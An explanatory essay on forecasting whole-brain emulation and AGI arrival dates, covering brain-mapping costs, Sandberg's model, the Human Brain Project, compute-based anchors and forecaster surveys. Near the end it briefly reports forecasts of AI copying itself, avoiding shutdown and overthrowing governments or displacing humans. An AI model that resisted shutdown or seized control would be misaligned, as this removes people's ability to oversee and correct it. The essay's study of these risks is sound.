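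Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons remembers finding brain emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million because of new ways to enlarge tissue, colour-code neurons and automate the proofreading.

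Recording has further to go. Optical methods can sample about a million neurons 20 times a second, which makes 20 million readings. By Schons's figures, a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion readings a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If that continues, the wait is:

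*years = 10 × ln(readings needed / readings now) / ln 5*

This gives about 41 years for the mouse and 85 for the human, or roughly 2067 and 2111. Schons gives much earlier dates because he expects researchers to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules instead of recording every neuron. He calls this approach speculative, so a forecaster who doubts it has good reason to give a later date.

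### Dates from computing trends

Earlier forecasts concentrated on computers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop in Oxford. They thought emulation had a clearer path than AI because its goal was well defined and existing technology seemed to lead towards it, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success.

They estimated when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain, by extending a slower trend based on ordinary computers and a faster one based on supercomputers:

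| What the model has to include | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 2068 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 2087 | 2044 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 2093 | 2048 |
| Individual molecules | 2201 | 2111 |

The consensus at the workshop was that one of the first three levels would be enough, which still leaves a range from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the second level is enough. With a budget of $1 million, only the faster trend gives a date before mid-century, but a budget of $1 billion would bring the slower trend's date forward to 2049. These dates cover only when a powerful enough computer would be available.

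### Sandberg's model

Sandberg added the other stages in 2014, using a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result and repeats the process many times. Each run has six steps:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on electrical activity within neurons, and convert it into a computing requirement.
2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
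3. Fit an S-shaped curve to a random resample of past computing prices, and find the year in which the budget buys enough power.
4. Draw the year, within the next 30, in which serious research on brain-scale scanning begins.
5. Draw how long scanning takes from then (centred on ten years, with a standard deviation of ten) and, separately, how long neuroscientists take to learn to turn a scan into a working model (with a standard deviation of 30).
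6. Take the latest of the three dates.

*arrival = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)*

Across 100,000 runs, the median arrival date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last stage to be ready in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The 2064 date is based only on the runs in which emulation arrives. In 20% of runs, computing never became cheap enough. If those runs count as "never", the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2072. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate, but quoting 2064 without the condition overstates the model's probability of emulation by that date.

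The forecast changes greatly with how computing prices are modeled. An older dataset gives a median of 2059 among the runs that produce an emulation, but 51% of runs never do, so the overall probability of emulation never reaches 50%. This variant has both the earliest median date and the lowest chance that emulation ever happens. An exponential curve with no ceiling gives 2115, because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster gains after 2000.

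In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected to the ceiling. He could believe that computing costs would fall more slowly, but found it very implausible that they would soon stop falling forever while still far above the cost of a biological brain. He also pointed out that a fixed range of budgets implies an end to economic growth.

Hardware now looks like a smaller obstacle than the model assumed, since Zanichelli and colleagues consider experimental data the main barrier. Model runs limited by hardware tended to finish late, so removing that constraint would make the predicted date earlier. The date would then depend more on the neuroscience stage, which Sandberg found the hardest to estimate. He doubted that anyone could predict its length, because researchers won't know which past projects it resembles until they have done much of the work. He described the model's inputs in general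 as his own guesses.

### How the dates compare

Neuroscientists give much later dates than people who work on emulation. *What are memories made of?* reports a survey in which neuroscientists' median dates for the first emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

| Source | Human emulation | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Before mid-century | Computing power only |
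| Sandberg, 2014 | 2064 | Middle half of runs 2053–2080, if it ever arrives |
| *What are memories made of?* | 2125 | 10% by 2075, 90% by 2200 |
| Metaculus | 2073 | 2042–2207 |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s | Possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | "A few decades away" | None given |

The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, published its statement in May 2026. The institute also estimated three to eight years for emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly, the same range Schons gave. The two estimates are not independent, because one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report that Schons led. Sandberg also contributed to that report, so four of the six rows come from overlapping groups of people.

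Schons and the neuroscientists may give different dates partly because they define emulation differently. The survey was about extracting memories from preserved brains, so its respondents may have pictured a copy of a particular individual. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains and not to have any particular person's personality. The survey's late date is also imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Someone who expected emulation in 2112 would have answered 2125.

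These differences explain the gap between the animal dates less easily. Schons expects a fly emulation between about 2029 and 2034, while the neuroscientists don't expect even a worm, which has 300 neurons, until 2045. Neural activity in worms is hard to record, but a gap of more than a decade suggests that the two groups also disagree about how hard the work is.

### When every stage has to succeed

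A project with several stages invites an error that has little to do with hope or incentives. Suppose that recording, mapping and modelling each have a 50% chance of being good enough by 2060. If the stages are independent, the chance that all three will be ready is:

*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%*

If they stand or fall together, perhaps because all three depend on one funding programme, the chance is 50%. Links of intermediate strength give intermediate answers. If each stage's date follows a bell curve and any two dates have a correlation of ρ, the chance is:

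*1/8 + (3 / 4π) × arcsin ρ*

With a standard deviation of 15 years for each stage, the date of even odds for the whole project moves as follows:

| Link between stages | All ready by 2060 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Stand or fall together | 50% | 2060 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 25% | 2069 |
| Independent | 12.5% | 2072 |

A forecaster who gives each of three stages an even chance of being complete by 2060, and then answers "2060" for brain emulation, has ignored the need for all three to succeed. If the stages are independent, that date is 12 years too early. But multiplying the three probabilities gives a date 12 years too late if the stages are completely linked. This second error is easy to miss because multiplying looks rigorous.

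The real stages are probably linked to some degree. Sandberg and Bostrom expected progress in one stage to create demand for the others, and slow progress to hold them back. Sandberg's model links scanning and neuroscience through a shared starting date but treats hardware as independent of both. None of these calculations covers stages that have to happen in order. Three 15-year stages take 15 years in parallel and 45 in sequence. Schons describes the real pipeline as having dozens of sequential steps.

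Nobody seems to have measured which of these errors emulation forecasters make. A survey could ask each person for a median date for every stage and for the whole project. If someone's date for the whole project were earlier than their date for the latest stage, it would show that they had overlooked the need to complete every stage.

### Henry Markram's ten years

The date of one prominent forecast for a computer model of the human brain has already passed. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years", as Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reported. When his rival Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain that November, Markram challenged the claim in an open letter to the company.

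The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with Markram as its director and a promise of €1 billion in funding. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, he said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In the four years since his earlier forecast, his predicted date had moved back four years, from 2019 to about 2023. This fits the pattern of an arrival date that always stays the same distance away, but two statements are little evidence of a pattern, and he may have meant ten years from the start of funding.

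Other neuroscientists objected almost immediately. In July 2014 they published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, which called the project divisive. More than 800 scientists signed it. According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), the signatories threatened a boycott over the project's narrow approach and poor governance, and they included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel prize in 2014. A mediation committee of 27 scientists then agreed with the critics on almost every point, with two members dissenting, Scientific American reported in 2015. Reviewers for the European Commission told the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*.

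In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a related venture that Markram had founded, released a simulation of 30,000 rat neurons, which *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* describes as a disappointment to critics. To reach the human brain's 86 billion neurons by 2023, the team would have had to double the size of its simulation every four and a half months for eight years.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It had received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, but a 40% funding shortfall can't explain how far it fell short of that goal. It produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients. The project maintains that it delivered what it set out to do, citing a 2012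 goal of laying the "technical foundation" for a new kind of brain research. It has a case by that standard, but Markram's own forecast was wrong.

The planning fallacy fits this record well, since Markram gave a date for his own project that was much too early and was more sceptical of someone else's. Incentives also fit. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether Markram believed his own date. If he privately expected a later one, such as 2040, the funding incentive is the better explanation; otherwise, the planning fallacy is.

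The critics also had interests at stake. Many were eligible for the project's money, and the letter followed a decision to cut research on cognitive neuroscience, after which 18 laboratories left. But they were right about the simulation, and this is one of the few cases in which neuroscientists' pessimism can be checked against the outcome.

### Biases that may be stronger for emulation

Hope of personal survival is the bias most likely to be stronger in forecasts of brain emulation than in forecasts of AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom listed "digital immortality" among the reasons to care about emulation, and *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people for later revival, describes emulation as a long-standing hope for reviving preserved brains. The motive is well documented, but its effect on forecast dates is conjecture because Pattie Maes's data on uploading are lost.

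Schons thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see a human emulation. His forecast seems to fit the Maes-Garreau law, although the generic emulation he describes would not save any of them from death. The neuroscientists' median of 2125 is beyond almost any respondent's lifetime, so hope can't have had much influence on that answer.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and the Metaculus date comes from 173 forecasters. With so few people, one person's error can spread further and a financial interest can have more influence. Philip Shiu, one of the 2025 report's five authors, disclosed that he holds shares in Eon Systems. Nobody has shown that the field's small size or a financial interest has made emulation dates earlier or later.

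Emulation forecasters also get little feedback. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to immediately attempting an invertebrate emulation, but 18 years later nobody has finished one that behaves like the whole animal. They gave no date, so this can't count as a failed forecast. The fly forecasts will provide a better test by 2034. Lack of feedback lets errors persist in either direction, but doesn't itself make dates too early or too late.

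Neuroscientists know in detail what is missing. This could make their dates too late, as it may have done for the AI experts Hanson asked, or it could make them the most accurate forecasters available. The survey measured how late their dates are but can't show whether that lateness is a bias. Individual experience is mixed. Schons became more optimistic after a year of study, while a published researcher on emulation who commented on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* had become much more pessimistic over time.

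### If AGI arrives first

Some people once expected emulation to come before other forms of human-level AI. The main argument, which Sandberg and Bostrom set out, is that a team could reproduce a brain's intelligence without understanding how the brain produces it, as long as they knew how its parts behave and connect. Hanson's estimates of slow progress in AI subfields also supported this expectation.

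The argument lost force when neural networks acquired broad abilities through training, because their developers didn't need a theory of intelligence either. Unequal funding also widened the gap between AI and emulation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, AI now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while emulation probably gets tens of millions at most.

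If AGI does come first, it could do much of the remaining research. A forecaster then has to consider two routes:

*emulation date = earlier of (date without AGI, date of AGI + further work)*

If human researchers alone would achieve brain emulation in 2090, but AGI arrives in 2045 and emulation follows ten years later, the forecast is 2055. Neither the roadmap's computing dates nor Sandberg's model includes this route through AGI, and the survey question for neuroscientists did not mention AI. Someone who expects AGI by 2050 can therefore give a much earlier emulation date than the neuroscientists without disagreeing with them about the brain.

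Estimates of how long brain emulation would take after superintelligent AI arrives are disputed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that superintelligent AI would remove every obstacle except the physical ones. Scanning a human brain in a year would still take about 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand workers. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to record an important molecule could not go back for it. The team would therefore want to test the whole process on mice first. The essay estimates that all this would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year.

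The largest uncertainty is how connections between neurons change over hours and days. Current methods that show individual connections in enough detail kill the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same connections change. AI might help researchers avoid this problem through simulations or experiments on neurons grown in a dish, but nobody knows how many measurements it would need. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole pipeline as much as it speeds up parts of it, because chemistry and physics limit how fast many steps can go.

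Metaculus forecasters seem to expect a long delay between AGI and human mind uploading. On the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 of them gave a probability of 1.5%. This is compatible with the estimate of a year or so, which assumes superintelligent AI and someone willing to spend around $10 billion on the project. An AGI that only matches human experts might need decades, and people who already have AGI might not care enough about emulation to pay for it.

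If forecasters expect AGI to develop brain emulation, any error in their AGI date also shifts their emulation date. In the example above, a forecaster who out of enthusiasm predicts AGI in 2035 instead of 2045 will also predict emulation in 2045 instead of 2055, even if they have no bias about neuroscience.

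## Brain-inspired AI and the brain as a yardstick

If AI developers can learn enough from a partial copy of the brain, neuroscience could lead to AGI well before anyone emulates a whole human brain. A forecaster who considers only full emulation will miss that route. Other forecasters use the brain as a yardstick. They estimate how much computing a brain does, or how much it took to produce one, and then estimate when machines will be able to do as much.

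### AI from partial knowledge of the brain

In answers published by The Conversation, Nick Bostrom argues that neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI might not require a full understanding of the brain. Researchers already know that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from rewards, and that it processes sensory input in layers. He suggests perhaps only a few more basic principles are missing. Once these are found, programmers could adapt them without copying the messy biological details.

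He also argues that work towards emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI first. Suppose an emulation team's recordings of mice reveal the rule a brain uses to learn a new task from a few examples. An AI company could try that rule in an ordinary neural network within weeks, while the emulation team still had most of a brain left to scan. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, treats the two technologies as coupled, so that people trying to build an emulation may get neuromorphic AI instead.

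Either brain emulation or neuromorphic AI could arrive first. An emulation team could copy a brain without understanding it, but neuromorphic AI requires someone to work out the principles of brain function that are still missing. Neuroscientists could collect a great deal of data without learning anything an AI company can use.

### Leaving a route out, or listing too many

Epoch AI reviewed five models for forecasting transformative AI. One covers whole brain emulation, but none includes a separate neuromorphic route. Epoch AI suggests treating the emulation date as a kind of upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, in case other methods fail or progress very slowly. If partial knowledge of the brain is enough to build transformative AI, that limit is too late.

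Forecasters can easily leave out neuromorphic AI because its boundaries are vague. Today's neural networks borrow loosely from the brain and nearly fit the definition. A forecaster who counts them as ordinary AI may then forget that AI could also borrow ideas neuroscientists have yet to discover.

Suppose a forecaster gives ordinary AI a 40% chance of producing AGI by 2050 and emulation a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

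*1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 43%*

Adding a neuromorphic route with a 15% chance gives:

*1 − 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 52%*

If the total probability of AGI rises by about one percentage point a year, leaving out neuromorphic AI makes the median date eight or nine years too late. AGI can arrive by any one route, but an emulation project has to complete every stage, so forgetting a stage makes the forecast date too early.

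Listing many possible routes can make a forecast arrival date too early. People tend to judge an event more probable when the ways it could happen are listed separately, which is called the unpacking effect. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. The students put natural causes at 58% when they judged them as a whole, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. About 92% of deaths were natural, so listing the causes made the estimate for natural deaths more accurate and the estimate for unnatural deaths less accurate.

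A forecaster who lists eight routes to AGI may feel that each deserves at least a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, 10% each gives a 57% chance that at least one succeeds. If the evidence supports only 3% each, the chance is 22%. Naming unlikely examples can also lower an estimate. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people gave death from disease a lower probability when the question named some uncommon diseases before adding "any other disease". Mentioning brain-inspired AI in a question about AGI might therefore raise or lower the estimates.

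### The dispute over IBM's cat

In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and almost nine trillion connections, more than in a cat's cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The description "cat-scale" was accurate as a count, but it was easy to misread as a claim that IBM had simulated a cat's brain.

In an open letter, Henry Markram objected that the neurons in IBM's simulation were simple points, without the branches and internal chemistry of real ones. He judged the simulation less complex than an ant's brain. The simulation also ran far slower than a living brain, and its wiring followed general patterns in mammals, not a map of any particular cat's brain. Markram was defending a rival project, but that doesn't affect the technical point.

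In 2012, Modha's team simulated about 530 billion neurons, roughly six times as many as a human brain has, but the simulation did not produce AGI. This is the best evidence that the number of neurons doesn't determine ability.

Developers of neuromorphic hardware still advertise neuron counts. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented its Darwin Monkey machine, which uses about 2,000 watts and has more than two billion neurons and over 100 billion connections. That is around 50 connections per neuron, compared with a thousand or more in a human brain.

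Neuromorphic hardware can save a lot of energy on suitable tasks, but developers trained the leading AI models of 2026 on graphics processors and similar chips, so it gives little reason to expect AGI early. Brain-inspired ideas could still contribute by running on ordinary chips, but counting artificial neurons would not show that contribution.

### When a number pulls an estimate

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a number the person has just considered. In 1974 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number had no bearing on the question.

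Forecasters may have good reasons to start from an estimate of the brain's computing power. They would be anchoring if they gave that estimate more weight than those reasons justify, or adjusted too little after learning something new. Anchoring on a low estimate would lead to earlier forecast dates, and anchoring on a high one would lead to later dates.

### Moravec's estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of the first to date human-level AI from computing trends. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job:

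1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion.

To check his estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec used Deep Blue, which had a thirtieth of that power and played chess about as well as Garry Kasparov. This fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this plausible but had no separate measurement of it, so the check is weak.

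Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his expectations had changed:

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second | Machine | Power available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | Supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

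His date moved by more than 45 years, mostly because he assumed a smaller budget, having stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant AI project. His view of the brain mattered less. In his 1974 chart, the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the requirement from one trillion to 100 trillion operations adds ten years, and cutting the budget from billions of dollars to $1,000 adds at least 30.

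In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the computing power needed for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 computer to have it by 2030. Critics often say that he predicted human-level AI itself for 2010. The hardware came early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and exceeded ten trillion operations a second. No human-level AI followed, though Moravec had argued that nobody would tie up such an expensive machine to imitate one person. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted a robot with human intellectual abilities for 2040.

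### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to *run* a mind. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, estimated the total computing needed to *train* one. At Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first 32 years. OpenAI used about that many to train GPT-3, its leading model in 2020, but GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI.

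Cotra made several guesses at how much computing the training would take, which she called biological anchors. One was the computing a brain does over a human lifetime, and another was all the computing done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. Others were based on the size of the brain or the genome. According to Epoch AI, the guesses ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. She weighted them and then projected three trends: the price of computing, the amount developers would spend on it, and improvements in algorithms that reduce the operations needed for the same result. The forecast date was the year developers could afford the training.

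The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* reports. In 2022, Cotra moved her 50% date to 2040. She also gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, according to Convergence Analysis. Epoch AI notes that she had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which explains part of the change.

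Cotra has since revised her forecast further. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she gave about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

### What a thousandfold error costs

Estimates of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. To anyone with exponential growth bias, that sounds fatal to the forecast. If computing power multiplies by *g* each year, the error moves the date by:

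*years = ln(1,000) / ln(g)*

| Growth in computing | Shift in the date (years) |
|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 20 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 15 |
| Doubling every year | 10 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 5.4 |
| 4.5-fold a year | 4.6 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 2.9 |

Moravec reported the first three rates for computers after the Second World War, in the 1980s and in the late 1990s. A common estimate is that the computing used to train leading AI models grew 4.5-fold a year up to 2024. Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites a more recent figure of 3.6-fold a year, based on data from 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans. At that pace, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast date by slightly more than five years. Algorithms have also become about three times as efficient each year. With both trends combined, effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, and the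 same error shifts the date by less than three years.

The forecast date now depends more on how fast computing grows than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Alexander describes the gap in Cotra's model as about a trillionfold, which would take 22 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. These times hold only while that growth continues. If money or electricity ran short and computing went back to doubling every two years, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would again shift the date by 20 years.

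### Does the brain say anything about the date?

These calculations all assume that AGI arrives when computing reaches a target taken from biology. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects that assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written mostly as imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the amount of available computing can be read off a graph.

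Yudkowsky compares computing with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computing just as differently, and that people accept the computing comparison only because they know less about it.

He also expects forecasts based on current methods to tend to be too late, because knowledge accumulates and researchers will probably find methods that need less computing than any they can describe today. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that they would halve the computing required every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this implied only a 50-fold gain since 2006. Researchers could then have matched the AI of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing, which he found absurd.

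One reply is that a biological figure can still serve as an upper limit. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec argue that evolution produced intelligence blindly, so engineers with as much computing should manage it too. Yudkowsky answers that, by that reasoning, computers should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders. Cotra's forecast can also be read as an upper limit, the date by which today's methods would be enough if nobody found better ones. A breakthrough would then bring AGI forward without refuting the model. This reading requires that today's methods would work with the computing available by that date.

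In his retrospective, Alexander judges Cotra's approach more favourably than Yudkowsky did. By 2026, no new paradigm had made her measurements irrelevant, and more computing still produced better AI fairly predictably. The choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Her large error was in the efficiency of algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200% a year. Yudkowsky had attacked that assumption with his 2006 example, and the error made her date too late, as he expected.

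Anchoring doesn't explain this error well. Cotra started from a study of image recognition in which the computing required had halved every 16 months. She then chose the slower rate of two to three years, partly because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards transformative AI. The computing required actually halved about every eight months, so the study's figure would have been closer than hers. Cotra also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

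When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander sees the new median's match with current opinion as a point in the method's favour. But the match is weak evidence that 2030 is right, because the current forecasts can't be checked yet either, and some of the forecasters had deferred to Cotra or learned from the model.

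## How much of the disagreement among experts is bias

The most prominent forecasts of late 2026 are more than 20 years apart, but they concern different events. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. The latest come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, whose members answered in April and May.

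Two November interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel add individual views. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Patel interviewed Christiano, a leading safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, together.

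| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Medians from May to November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
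| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, and Christiano's forecast makes a similar assumption. Both LEAP groups give their condition an 80% chance of holding.

### How one probability becomes a decade

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, AI will speed up its own development enough to produce systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed on a lot and didn't consider the difference in probability huge.

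Suppose two people disagree only about the chance *p* of such an explosion before 2029. If it doesn't happen, both spread their remaining probability evenly over the next 30 years. For *p* below 50%, the median is:

*median = 2029 + 30 × (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)*

| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median date |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2040 |
| 35% | 2035 |
| 45% | 2031 |
| 55% | Before 2029 |

A difference of 35 percentage points in the probability of one event moves the median by more than 11 years. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so one piece of evidence four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise it to 50%.

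Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation across all LEAP questions to disagreement between experts and half to uncertainty within each expert's answers. Even if bias caused every difference between the experts' central forecasts, removing it would reduce the standard deviation of the combined forecast by only about 29% (1 − √½), assuming each expert stayed equally unsure.

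### The same question, with money at stake

Some biases should weaken when people answer the same question, have a reason to be accurate and argue at length. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) met all three conditions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results for two questions about advanced AI. The first was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The second was when a single system would pass four tests: holding a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, answering questions from many fields, solving programming problems, and learning an Atari game quickly.

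| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Four tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

After months of discussion, superforecasters and experts still differed by 25 percentage points on the probability of AGI by 2050. The standard deviation of answers to the AGI question fell by 42% among superforecasters but rose by 207% among AI experts. On the four-test question, it fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts.

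The 207% rise is based on answers from only five AI experts, so one person could have caused it. If they had begun with 40%, 45%, 45%, 50% and 50%, and one of those at 50% had moved to 73% while the others stayed put, the standard deviation would have roughly tripled. The four-test question also had a small sample, with only nine AI experts answering.

The superforecasters' convergence is also hard to interpret. The true answers would not be known for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. People can get better at such predictions without learning anything about AI.

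The same people also gave conflicting answers to similar questions. In an unpaid survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, although the group had given about a 21% chance of Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. The survey set a high bar for AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, so different definitions could explain the gap. Definitions can't explain why the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance before 2100. The second period includes the first, so some people must have contradicted themselves.

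The superforecasters of 2022 expected the four-test system 14 years later than the experts did, whereas LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts. LEAP's superforecasters also gave an earlier date than its experts (2028 rather than 2030) for a nearer milestone, AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The comparison with 2022 is imperfect because the panels and questions had changed, but it counts against the idea that superforecasters consistently give later dates than experts.

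### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents try to find out why they disagree (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). For eight weeks, 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 people concerned about AI read, wrote and talked. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

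Sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk debated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

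Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, since each side could summarise the other's arguments. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it well either. The organisers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

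The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about what would happen after AI became powerful. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who saw only those two dates could easily think the groups were disagreeing about when AI will become capable, when their dispute was about power and control.

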